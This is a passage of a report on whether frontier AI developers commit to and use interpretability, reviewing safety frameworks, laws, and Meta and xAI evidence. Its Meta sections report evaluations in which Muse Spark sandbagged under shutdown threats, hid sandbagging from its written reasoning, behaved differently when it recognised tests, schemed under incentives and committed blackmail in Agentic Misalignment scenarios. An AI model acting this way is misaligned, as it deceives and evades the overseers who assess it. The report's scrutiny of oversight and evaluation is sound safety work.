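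On this evidence, Mistral has not shown that it passes any of the five tests. It fails the policy test because it has no safety framework. Its silence on the other four doesn't prove that it fails them, but its leaders' statements about the risks give little reason to expect an unpublished interpretability project, at least for safety purposes. Mistral does release the weights of several models, so outside researchers can study their internals without its help.

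Mistral's failing grade also suggests that region alone does not explain the results, since the other two companies that failed are American and Chinese. Mistral has not published safety research, even though it is based in the European Union, which has stricter AI laws than the United States, and works in a business culture where publishing policy documents is normal.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

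Another well-known ranking, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), instead measures how much companies tell the public about their models. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company out of 100 on what it discloses about the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. Transparency here means documentation, not Hubinger's tools for seeing inside a model.

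Researchers invited 23 companies to take part in a transparency index. Seven prepared reports about themselves, and the researchers wrote reports on six more. The average score was 40.69. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored in the middle. A ranking of interpretability research would look very different, with Anthropic near the top.

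The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since then may overstate the decline in disclosure, because the researchers added new criteria and graded some companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. They also found that companies that release their models' weights don't always score well. DeepSeek and Meta both develop open models and scored poorly, according to Exame. Outsiders can examine the weights of these companies' open models, but often can't find out what data the companies used to train them.

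## What safety frameworks say about interpretability

Anthropic has come closer than any other frontier developer to promising that it will examine the inside of its models. It set a goal of doing so by October 2026, then retired the goal that month without replacing it. Google DeepMind leaves interpretability out of its safety framework altogether, and OpenAI and Meta use related terms mainly to describe reasoning that a person can read.

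A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including xAI, Microsoft and South Korea's Naver, but none from China. In these policies, a company may commit to a safeguard, set a target date for it, or merely name it as something it might adopt. Only a firm commitment passes the policy test, though a dated target comes close.

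### Anthropic's plan and its retired goal

Anthropic's promises appear in several documents. The main one is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap (a list of goals with target dates) and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

For each level of AI capability, Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic has done more with interpretability tools than any other developer, but the policy includes interpretability only in the company's own plans, and only at the level where AI could automate the work of large research teams. At that level, Anthropic plans systematic alignment assessments that meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability. It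 recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The argument could draw on internal restrictions, monitoring of behaviour and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. Interpretability could supply some of that evidence, but so could ordinary tests.

A footnote weakens the plan further, because Anthropic explains there that its list of plans only summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents. The interpretability commitment came from the Roadmap, as part of a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The constitution is Anthropic's public description of how it wants its models to behave.

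Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the Roadmap, has the full text of the goal, which the company set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 October. Before public release, Anthropic would assess any model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. It would also assess certain powerful internal models within a reasonable time after its staff began using them. The assessments would include interpretability, with the aim of producing "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone".

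This goal required the tools to reveal something that behavioural tests had missed. Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested would count, for example. The standard was well chosen, because a company could keep a promise just to "use interpretability" by running a probe and printing the result. Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the rest of the assessments but only moderately confident about the interpretability part. It worried, among other things, that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take too long to finish before release.

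Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October. It reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that interpretability has become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, include evidence from it. Other parts of the goal had gone less well. Anthropic had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. The company said it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment, and it promised at a minimum to keep the public constitution up to date in the meantime.

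Anthropic therefore seems to have dropped the promise but kept the practice. Its update doesn't show that it met its own standard, because a system card can include evidence that adds nothing to the behavioural results. In the Roadmap, Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could be as soon as early 2027. But that passage doesn't mention interpretability, and the plan in version 3.4 of the policy summarises a goal that no longer exists.

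If a risk report describes a safeguard, the policy requires Anthropic to either keep to that description or report any noteworthy change. The company must also discuss changes to the Roadmap. Anthropic could stop using interpretability without breaking these rules, as long as it reported the change.

People disagree about how much such arrangements are worth. Anthropic calls the Roadmap's entries public goals rather than hard commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the new policy contained almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, was more sympathetic. It argued that honesty about a company's constraints was better than commitments the company would not follow in practice,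 but raised the concern that competitors would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. What happened to the interpretability goal supports both views. Anthropic was able to withdraw the goal, less than three weeks after the target date, because it was not binding. But Anthropic also announced the withdrawal, reported on each part of the goal and admitted where it had fallen short.

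Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting its legal duties in California. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers risks including sabotage by AI and loss of control, along with the company's safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response. The announcement does not mention interpretability. It distinguishes the framework from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and can go beyond the law. The goal that Anthropic retired was also voluntary.

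### OpenAI's "faithfully and interpretably"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. The company was still applying it in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's ideas for keeping a misaligned model in check is to have the model provide its reasoning "faithfully and interpretably".

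This phrase concerns the model's written output, so it belongs with chain-of-thought monitoring, although it looks like a commitment to interpretability. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and interpretable, in this sense, if a reader can follow it.

The word "faithfully" does allow for a use of interpretability. Written reasoning can omit what decided an answer, so OpenAI might check that reasoning against the model's activations. It could also test the model's answers, and the phrase doesn't commit OpenAI to either method.

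It is also unclear how faithful the reasoning would have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the framework, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but found the proposed safeguards against them inadequate. Its broader complaint was that OpenAI generally didn't specify how much assurance a safeguard must provide, which made the framework a weak commitment. This has since become a practical problem because monitorability fell with Astra, and OpenAI had no minimum standard for judging whether the decline was acceptable.

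OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), it shows how the company's practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has sections on safety mitigations, incidents and advice from outside experts, but none on interpretability.

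### Google DeepMind's omission

The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* does not mention interpretability, although the company has a well-known interpretability team and uses probes to monitor Gemini.

Interpretability has an obvious place in Google DeepMind's framework, under the formal capability level for stealth and situational awareness that version 3.1 introduced. A model reaches this level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company must then periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including the risk from important uses by its own staff. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, and the framework gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example.

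The promise to act is fairly firm, but it leaves the choice of safeguard open. Chain-of-thought monitoring is also an awkward example for this level, because a model that is good at evading oversight may be good at controlling what it writes. Google DeepMind could also use probes, since it lists monitoring and auditing among its possible safeguards and interpretability tools could serve for both. A footnote to that list cites the company's longer technical paper on AGI safety, which discusses interpretability as a way to strengthen other protections, but the citation does not commit the company to using it.

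Google DeepMind may also accept the risk from a model at this level if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would lead to significant harm. This judgement has to cover situations that testers have not tried, and the model may recognise the tests they do try. Evidence from the model's activations would therefore be valuable, and Anthropic sought it for Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind requires an assessment but does not require it to include such evidence.

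### Meta and xAI

Meta does use the word "interpretability" in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The company commits to publishing a report with each frontier release and to disclosing any known issue that could make its safety tests a poor guide to real risks. One example is a training change that reduces interpretability, including evidence that training may lead the model to obscure its reasoning.

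This is a firmer promise than OpenAI's, because Meta would have to tell the public about a specific problem. Meta's example concerns written reasoning, but the wording is broad enough to cover a change that makes activations harder to study. Meta promises to report a loss of interpretability, but it doesn't promise to use interpretability. A company that never looked at its model's activations would be unlikely to notice that they had become harder to understand, so it would have nothing to report.

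Meta also describes the danger that a model will recognise a test and change its behaviour to satisfy the testers. It says it takes this into account when judging how reliable its evaluations are. It also names a tool to counter hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. The tool, LlamaFirewall, works partly by auditing the model's chain of thought.

xAI relied on a test of answers in the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework. Its limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says in response to neutral questions. xAI can run MASK without examining any activations. The limit was also lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have met it.

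The other four companies' promises compare as follows.

| Company | Examining activations or weights | Reading written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dated goal, now retired, and a summary of it in the main policy | No specific promise |
| OpenAI | No specific promise | An example of a possible safeguard |
| Google DeepMind | Absent | An example of a possible safeguard |
| Meta | At most, a duty to disclose training changes that make it harder | A duty to disclose evidence that training obscures reasoning |

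None of these entries is a binding requirement to examine a model's internals. Anthropic would have come close to passing the policy test between February and October 2026, but it no longer does.

### Chinese commitments and guidance

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks by June 2026. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that 16 companies committed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to developing and publishing frameworks for severe risks. They included Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, and Mistral, which also has no framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

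All three Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body, organised the commitments. The 17 participating companies agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, "enhance model transparency" and do research on frontier safety.

"Model transparency" here means disclosure. Companies commit to telling the public about their safety practices and about a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits. A good model card would meet this commitment. The commitment to safety research could include interpretability, but companies can meet it with other work.

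Government guidance comes closer to addressing interpretability. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published by the country's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024, listed poor explainability as a risk of AI models. It called on developers to explain a system's internal structure and reasoning more clearly. Version 2.0, from September 2025, still lists explainability among the problems developers should work on.

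This is a more direct request to understand models than anything in Google DeepMind's framework, but it is weak in practice because the document is guidance and developers face no penalty under it for ignoring the advice. "Explainability" is also a looser term than interpretability. A developer could improve explainability by having a chatbot give reasons for its answers, and those reasons might be as unreliable as any other written reasoning. The guidance sets no test that would distinguish such reasons from an explanation based on the model's activations.

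### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have made rules for frontier developers, but none requires interpretability. They require companies to have a process for managing severe risks and mostly let them choose the technical methods.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Under the law, large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, release transparency reports with new models, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic supported the law partly because it leaves developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures.

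SB 53 could still make a promise about interpretability enforceable, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes under the law, and the state can seek fines if it does not. Maginative said this put "legal teeth" behind promises that most companies had already made voluntarily. If a company's framework said it would examine every new model's activations before release, the company would break the law by skipping the examination. It could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and justify it.

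This gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of their legal frameworks. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in its interpretability goal, and a lawyer would probably have advised against making it enforceable. A company can aim higher in a voluntary roadmap because missing a goal brings only some embarrassment. The legally enforceable promises are therefore the ones companies are surest of keeping, which don't yet include interpretability.

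New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, starting in January 2027. It doesn't require them to study their models' internals.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, goes into more technical detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks. The chapter's examples of suitable safeguards include emerging techniques for gaining transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning. Like Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the Code therefore lists reading a model's text as an option. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta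 declined to sign in July 2025.

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. To do this, they must supply clear instructions and information about the system's accuracy and limits, which they can do without knowing which internal features were active when the system rejected someone.

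The two state laws are close to the disclosure rules that Amodei asked for in 2025, but neither specifically requires companies to disclose how they use interpretability. A company that doesn't use it can therefore comply without saying so.

### Silence in a framework

Google DeepMind is the best evidence that a company may do interpretability work it has not promised. It runs probes on Gemini, but its framework gives no indication of this. Similarly, Anthropic withdrew its goal in its October update while reporting that it used interpretability more than before. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks alone are therefore not enough to conclude that either company never examines its models' internals.

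Companies also have a legitimate reason not to name methods. Anthropic found that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer's safety argument must establish. Interpretability methods change especially fast. If Google DeepMind had promised in early 2024 to inspect every model with sparse autoencoders, it would have committed itself to a method that disappointed its own researchers within two years.

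But this argument is only a reason not to name a particular tool, and Anthropic's retired goal did not name one. The goal was to obtain information that behavioural tests could not provide, so Anthropic could have met it with steering vectors one year and natural language autoencoders the next. A company that wanted flexibility could adopt the same standard and promise to explain any release for which it had no such evidence.

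The delay to releases is probably a bigger obstacle. Some interpretability tools must be retrained for each new model, and Anthropic warned that the work might not be ready by the release date. If a company had made a binding commitment to do this work, it would then have to delay the release or break the commitment. A company without this commitment can release the model on schedule and finish the study afterwards, when the results can no longer affect the release decision.

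A company whose framework doesn't mention interpretability may still be doing that work, but the framework leaves it free to stop. Google DeepMind's framework would not require it to tell the public if it replaced its probes with a cheaper monitor that read only text, or if it moved its interpretability researchers to other projects. Outsiders would have to infer the change from model cards, research papers and staff departures.

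## Meta and xAI

Meta has published interpretability research but has not shown that it uses interpretability on its current Muse models. xAI had published no interpretability research as of the end of May 2026, and it has not shown that it uses any. Its founder, Elon Musk, says the company is working on interpretability, and it has advertised a job in the field.

| Test | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
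| Research | Passes | No papers by the end of May 2026 |
| Tools | Passes in part, on a small, older model | Not shown |
| Release and monitoring | Not shown | Not shown |
| Training | Not shown | Not shown, though Musk describes it as a goal |

Neither company's safety framework commits the company to examining a model's internals, so evidence of whether they invest in interpretability has to come from what they have published, said and done.

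### FAIR's research on Llama

Most of Meta's known interpretability work comes from FAIR, its long-standing research group. In 2024 FAIR released the LM Transparency Tool, which traces a prediction back to the parts of the network that produced it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., October 2025) tested whether a model's internal computation can be used to tell if a step in its written reasoning is correct.

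They worked on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model made by Meta, and adapted a method of finding circuits by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda, which resembles Anthropic's circuit tracing. A language model contains blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. The researchers replaced every MLP with a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder learns to reproduce what the block does to that input:

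$$\text{sparse autoencoder: } f(x) \approx x, \qquad \text{transcoder: } f(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

The transcoder can therefore take over the block's job while using only a few readable features at a time.

The researchers then had the altered model solve problems. For each step $i$ of its reasoning, they drew a graph $G_i$ showing how the input tokens and active features influenced the output. They pruned the graph to its most influential parts and summarised it as a fixed list of numbers $\phi(G_i)$, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. A classifier $f_\theta$ used these numbers to predict whether the step was correct:

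$$\hat{y}_i = f_\theta\big(\phi(G_i)\big).$$

To train and test the classifier, the researchers needed reasoning steps already marked as right or wrong. They generated logic and arithmetic problems that software could mark. They also used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A larger Llama model marked the steps for those problems, and people reviewed a substantial share of its marks.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best method using only the model's output probabilities | Linear probe |
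|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 54.2 |
| Word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 55.9 |

Each score is the percentage chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50. The graph classifier scored highest on every task. The linear probe did little better than guessing, although Google has found probes useful enough to run on Gemini. Apparently, the topic of a request is easier to detect from a model's activations than an arithmetic error is.

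A good ranking can still produce a great many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would also have to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 79% in logic. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong. Among 10,000 of them, a reviewer would expect 20 errors. The classifier would catch 19 of these and also flag

$$0.7917 \times 9{,}980 \approx 7{,}900$$

correct steps, or more than 400 false alarms for every real error.

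The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored 57.0 on word problems, worse than the best method that ignored the model's internals. After training on logic alone, it scored 44.4, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together brought the word-problem score back up to 70.6. The signs of an error seem to depend on the type of problem, so a developer would need labelled examples of each type it cared about.

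#### Correcting a mistake

The researchers also used the graphs to repair individual errors. In one example, they asked the model to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and got 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplication. The researchers ran the model again up to that point with the feature set to zero. This time it added 14 and 7 before multiplying, and got 147.

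Zhao and colleagues fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough. These repairs are good evidence that the features helped cause the mistakes. But each is a single case, and the researchers do not present the technique as a general solution. They call the method too computationally intensive to be a practical checker and describe it as a scientific instrument. They chose a standard model over an advanced reasoning model because reasoning models search and backtrack, which makes a single step hard to isolate.

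### From Llama to Muse

Meta no longer builds its main products on the kind of model that FAIR studied. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, a reasoning model that came out of a nine-month overhaul of its initial training methods. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights.

Anyone can download the transcoders that FAIR trained for Llama 3.1 8B, along with the code and labelled data. But transcoders imitate the blocks of one particular network, so Meta would have to train new ones for Muse Spark, which would cost far more for a large model than for a small one. Meta would also have to get the method working on long reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately avoided. Outsiders can't try either without Muse Spark's weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, has said the company plans to release future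 versions openly.

FAIR's work easily passes the research test. It only partly passes the tools test. Llama 3.1 8B was a product that many people used, but a tool for it does not help anyone check Muse. Google DeepMind's tools for Gemma are weak evidence about Gemini for the same reason.

### Meta's safety teams

In the summer of 2025, Meta put all its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang in charge. Its TBD Lab group took the lead on the next large model. Hindustan Times' *Meet TBD Lab, Meta's Superintelligence SWAT Team* reports that Meta had recruited at least 18 researchers from OpenAI and offered some recruits from rival companies hundreds of millions of dollars. A shortage of money is therefore an unlikely reason for not studying Muse's internals.

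The reorganisation put FAIR's researchers and the builders of Meta's main models in the same division, which should have made it easier for them to work together. The reasoning study is slight evidence of this, because one of its five authors, Xianjun Yang, listed Meta Superintelligence Labs as his affiliation and the other four listed FAIR. But the paper doesn't show any connection to a release.

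For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe what each one does and estimate its size. The institute gave mechanistic interpretability as an example of relevant work. Meta named a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" within Meta Superintelligence Labs and an AI Security Team. It gave no staff numbers and linked to its safety report on Muse Spark instead of describing the teams' work. OpenAI and Anthropic both listed interpretability in their answers.

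Meta's answer suggests that interpretability is not a separate part of its safety organisation, though people on its safety teams may still work on it. Google DeepMind, which has one of the best-known interpretability teams in the industry, left the same question blank. What Meta's safety teams did when they had a new model to test is better evidence.

### How Meta tested Muse Spark

Meta has promised that its safety reports will explain how it tested its models, what it found and where its evaluations fell short. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is more than 150 pages long and unusually frank about the limits of its methods. The report lists both named safety teams as authors.

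#### Deliberate underperformance

Meta examined the danger of sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose so that its developer underestimates it. Meta first checked whether Muse Spark could do this by telling it to fail chemistry and biology questions while answering general knowledge questions normally. Scores on the first group fell by about 32 percentage points, and scores on the second by less than one. Meta then told the model to keep any sign of sandbagging out of its written reasoning too. A second model that read the transcripts still caught between 91% and 94% of the successful attempts, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

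That result is reassuring, but the plan came from the testers, so Meta also tested whether the model would underperform without being told to. In the harshest version of this test, Meta told Muse Spark that earlier versions of the model had been terminated after demonstrating concerning expertise, and that any model exceeding safe levels would be shut down immediately. Its average score fell by 3.6 points, with significant drops on two of the six question sets. It wrote about hiding or limiting its abilities in 15.2% of its answers, compared with 2.2% in the mildest version of the test.

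Meta then counted how often pressure turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened in 23% to 41% of cases where the monitor found strategic reasoning, and in 8% to 13% of cases where it found none. Models' answers vary from run to run, which may explain all of the changes in the second group. But if Muse Spark sometimes failed on purpose without writing about it, those failures would also be in that group, and nobody could identify them by reading the transcripts.

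Meta acknowledges that it relied on "black-box behavioral signals and verbalized reasoning" and may have missed strategic reasoning that the model did not write down. It adds that behavioural tests alone can't rule out a model clever enough to make the whole evaluation look credible. As an extra check, Meta compared Muse Spark's scores with the trend across other models and found no outliers. This would probably reveal a model hiding a large part of its ability, but not one hiding a small part.

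#### Recognising tests

Muse Spark also often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, told Meta that it had never seen a higher rate of evaluation awareness. The model called scenarios "alignment tests", sometimes mentioned Apollo by name, and reasoned that it should behave well because someone was assessing it.

Meta then compared answers in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. It found significant differences in three of the ten alignment evaluations it compared, although the document's summary gives the total as 20. One of the three was AbstentionBench, which checks whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information. Muse Spark correctly declined 82% of the time when it mentioned a test and 57% of the time when it did not. Meta found no sign that test awareness had affected its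 tests of dangerous capabilities, and concluded that the problem did not change its decision to release the model.

Meta rightly calls this comparison preliminary. The two groups of answers came from different questions. A question with an obvious trap may both look like a test and be easy to decline, so the 25-point gap may reflect differences between the questions much more than any effect of suspicion. Also, any answer in which the model was suspicious but didn't mention it went into the wrong group.

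Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided both problems because it weakened the model's suspicion in the same scenarios, whether or not the model had written about that suspicion. Steering would have given Meta a second check with different weaknesses.

Meta could also have tried a probe, which would have needed little extra data. It had already sorted thousands of answers by whether they mentioned a test, including 898 from a deception benchmark, of which it flagged 321. Meta could have trained a probe to separate the two groups, then used it to look for similar activations in answers that didn't mention a test. The probe might have detected only that the model was about to mention a test, so Meta would have had to check it on other data. Probes also don't work for everything, and FAIR got weak results with them on arithmetic.

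#### Release, monitoring and training

Evidence from inside the model would have helped Meta most in the sandbagging and test-awareness studies, but Meta used only answers and written reasoning in both. The full document's table of contents also lists no section on model internals, though this is a weaker sign because a test on activations could appear under another heading.

Meta's monitoring is harder to judge because the company withholds details that might help people get around it. Meta uses systems that detect persistent misuse of Muse. Some of these could be probes like the ones Google uses on Gemini, but Meta has not shown that it passes the release and monitoring test.

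The same goes for the training test. After Apollo found that Muse Spark would scheme if it had strong enough incentives, Meta said it was working on training the model to cooperate when its goals conflict with its developer's, but Meta did not connect this work to anything it had found inside the model. FAIR's repair of the arithmetic error doesn't meet the test either, because it changed the model's activations during one answer and did not retrain the model.

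### Later Muse models

Meta has since published a similar safety report on a version of Muse Spark that runs several agents at once. In July it released an updated model. The same two teams wrote Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), and its contents again list no section on internals.

One of the July results shows what Meta could gain from such a section. In a public test called Agentic Misalignment, a model manages email at a fictional company and can protect its goal, or avoid being replaced, only by doing something harmful such as blackmail. The original Muse Spark did something harmful in 47.7% of these scenarios, compared with 1.1% for version 1.1.

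Meta had said in April that it was working on this problem, so the model may really have improved. But over the same period, the model's score on a test of situational awareness, roughly how well a model understands what it is and its circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. A model that understands its situation better may also be better at spotting an artificial scenario. Anthropic faced the same ambiguity with Sonnet 4.5 and used steering to investigate it. A similar experiment on Muse Spark 1.1 would help show how much of its improvement depends on recognising the test.

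In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models so far. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon", so customers could use Muse Wonder before Meta published its detailed evidence. A shorter model card was available. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), the card covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control, and Meta assessed the remaining risk in all of these as moderate or lower with its safeguards in place.

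Meta also called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date". Meta built these models to keep working towards a user's goal when a task gets difficult and to try other approaches when one fails. This makes it more important to know why a model acts as it does, since an agent that keeps pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer.

### Musk's "debugger"

xAI makes the Grok models. In February 2026 Musk talked about them at length on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joined Collison as interviewer and asked how xAI would deal with reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

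Musk first answered that "reality is the best verifier". If a model designs a rocket engine, engineers can build it and see whether it works. Patel replied that a design can obey the laws of physics while the model misleads people about what it has done. An engine that runs well is no evidence that the model was honest about its weaknesses, and few chatbot requests can be tested physically.

When Patel asked again about xAI's technical approach, Musk said developers needed very good ways to "look inside the mind of the AI". He called this "one of the things we're working on" and said Anthropic had done a good job of it. He wanted debuggers that could trace a mistake to single neurons if necessary and show whether it came from the original training data, a later stage of training or an error in reinforcement learning. He compared this to stepping through a conventional program to find the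 faulty line. He admitted it was harder with AI but thought it was solvable.

This is close to what the training test requires. Anthropic did something similar when it traced Claude Opus 4.6's habit of switching languages to half-translated training examples. FAIR's arithmetic repair achieved the first half of Musk's idea on a small scale. The researchers found where a calculation went wrong but did not trace the fault back to the training data. However, the comparison with ordinary software is too optimistic, because a programmer wrote the faulty line and can usually read it, while nobody wrote a model's weights, and a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

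In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz suspects that Musk wants to use "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool used to inspect it, which may teach the model to hide problems. But Musk described finding the origin of a mistake, and a developer can do that and then correct the data without rewarding the model for passing inspection. xAI has not said which approach it intends.

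Interpretability ought to matter more to xAI than to most developers, given Musk's other views. In the same interview, he said he doesn't expect humans to stay in control of AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are. He hopes instead to give Grok the right values, chiefly a commitment to truth and a curiosity about the universe that would make it want humanity to continue. If xAI expects to lose control and depend on Grok's values, it has a strong reason to check them. Asking Grok isn't enough, because a model with bad values could still describe good ones.

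#### How many people work on it

Patel asked Musk what he was waiting for before expanding this research a hundredfold, and suggested that xAI could have hundreds of people on it. Musk began, "We have several hundred people who…", but broke off to explain why he prefers the word "engineer" to "researcher" and never finished the sentence. He then said that xAI was engineering a good debugger for the mind of the AI.

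Musk was more likely talking about xAI's technical staff in general than about several hundred people working on interpretability. That would be more people than Shallow Review estimated were reverse-engineering networks in the entire field.

### xAI's interpretability post

xAI was looking for at least one more person. On 26 February 2026 a job board posted xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Interpretability* (2026), an advertisement for a post in Palo Alto with a salary of $180,000 to $440,000. The successful candidate would study how data, activations and weights affect a model's behaviour, develop interpretability techniques for large models, and build the systems needed to use them in development and production.

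The advertisement is better evidence than the interview, because a company that advertises a job is at least prepared to spend money. It is also more relevant than FAIR's study, because xAI said the new employee would work on "production-ready models", whereas FAIR used a small model and disclaimed any practical use. If xAI did everything in the job description, it would pass the tools test and probably the monitoring half of the release test.

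But the advertisement is evidence of a plan, and either a company with an established interpretability team or one just starting could have posted it. xAI asked only for "some experience in interpretability". The same page lists an interpretability research post at Anthropic for $315,000 to $560,000. The two companies' pay ranges leave out shares and may cover different levels of seniority, so they don't prove that xAI values the work less, but an experienced researcher with both offers would have had a financial reason to seriously consider Anthropic's.

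The Future of Life Institute's count of safety papers ended only about three months after the advertisement, which left little time to hire someone, build tools for a large model and publish the results. xAI's record since 2023 is stronger evidence, because the company had released several generations of Grok by the end of the count and the institute had found no safety papers from it.

### Safety staff at xAI

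Reports about xAI's safety staff are worse than its publication record. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and urged the company to build one. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey that year, where it could have named any teams it had.

Mowshowitz wrote after the February interview that xAI's former safety team had left. By his account, Musk replied that safety teams at other companies are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". Mowshowitz is a commentator and a harsh critic of Musk, so his account deserves some caution, but it agrees with the institute's finding.

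Musk has a point about powerless teams. FAIR has produced good interpretability research for years, and there is no public sign that this research has ever held up a Meta release. A company could act on findings faster if the engineers who train a model also examined its internals, rather than leaving that to a separate group that writes papers. But interpretability tools are specialised, and many need rebuilding for every new model. Engineers who also have to ship the next version of Grok are likely to put that work off unless it is someone's main job. xAI seems to have accepted this in at least one case, since it has advertised an interpretability post.

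#### After the SpaceX acquisition

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, confirmed on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. The advertisement appeared more than three weeks later, so the acquisition did not immediately end xAI's plans for interpretability.

xAI became a benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose, in April 2023 but had already given up that status in May 2024, so the acquisition did not remove a legal duty to consider safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI still described itself as a benefit corporation in court in November 2024 and again as late as May 2025. The acquisition made xAI part of a much larger business, where a small interpretability team would be even harder for outsiders to see.

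### Published research and stated plans

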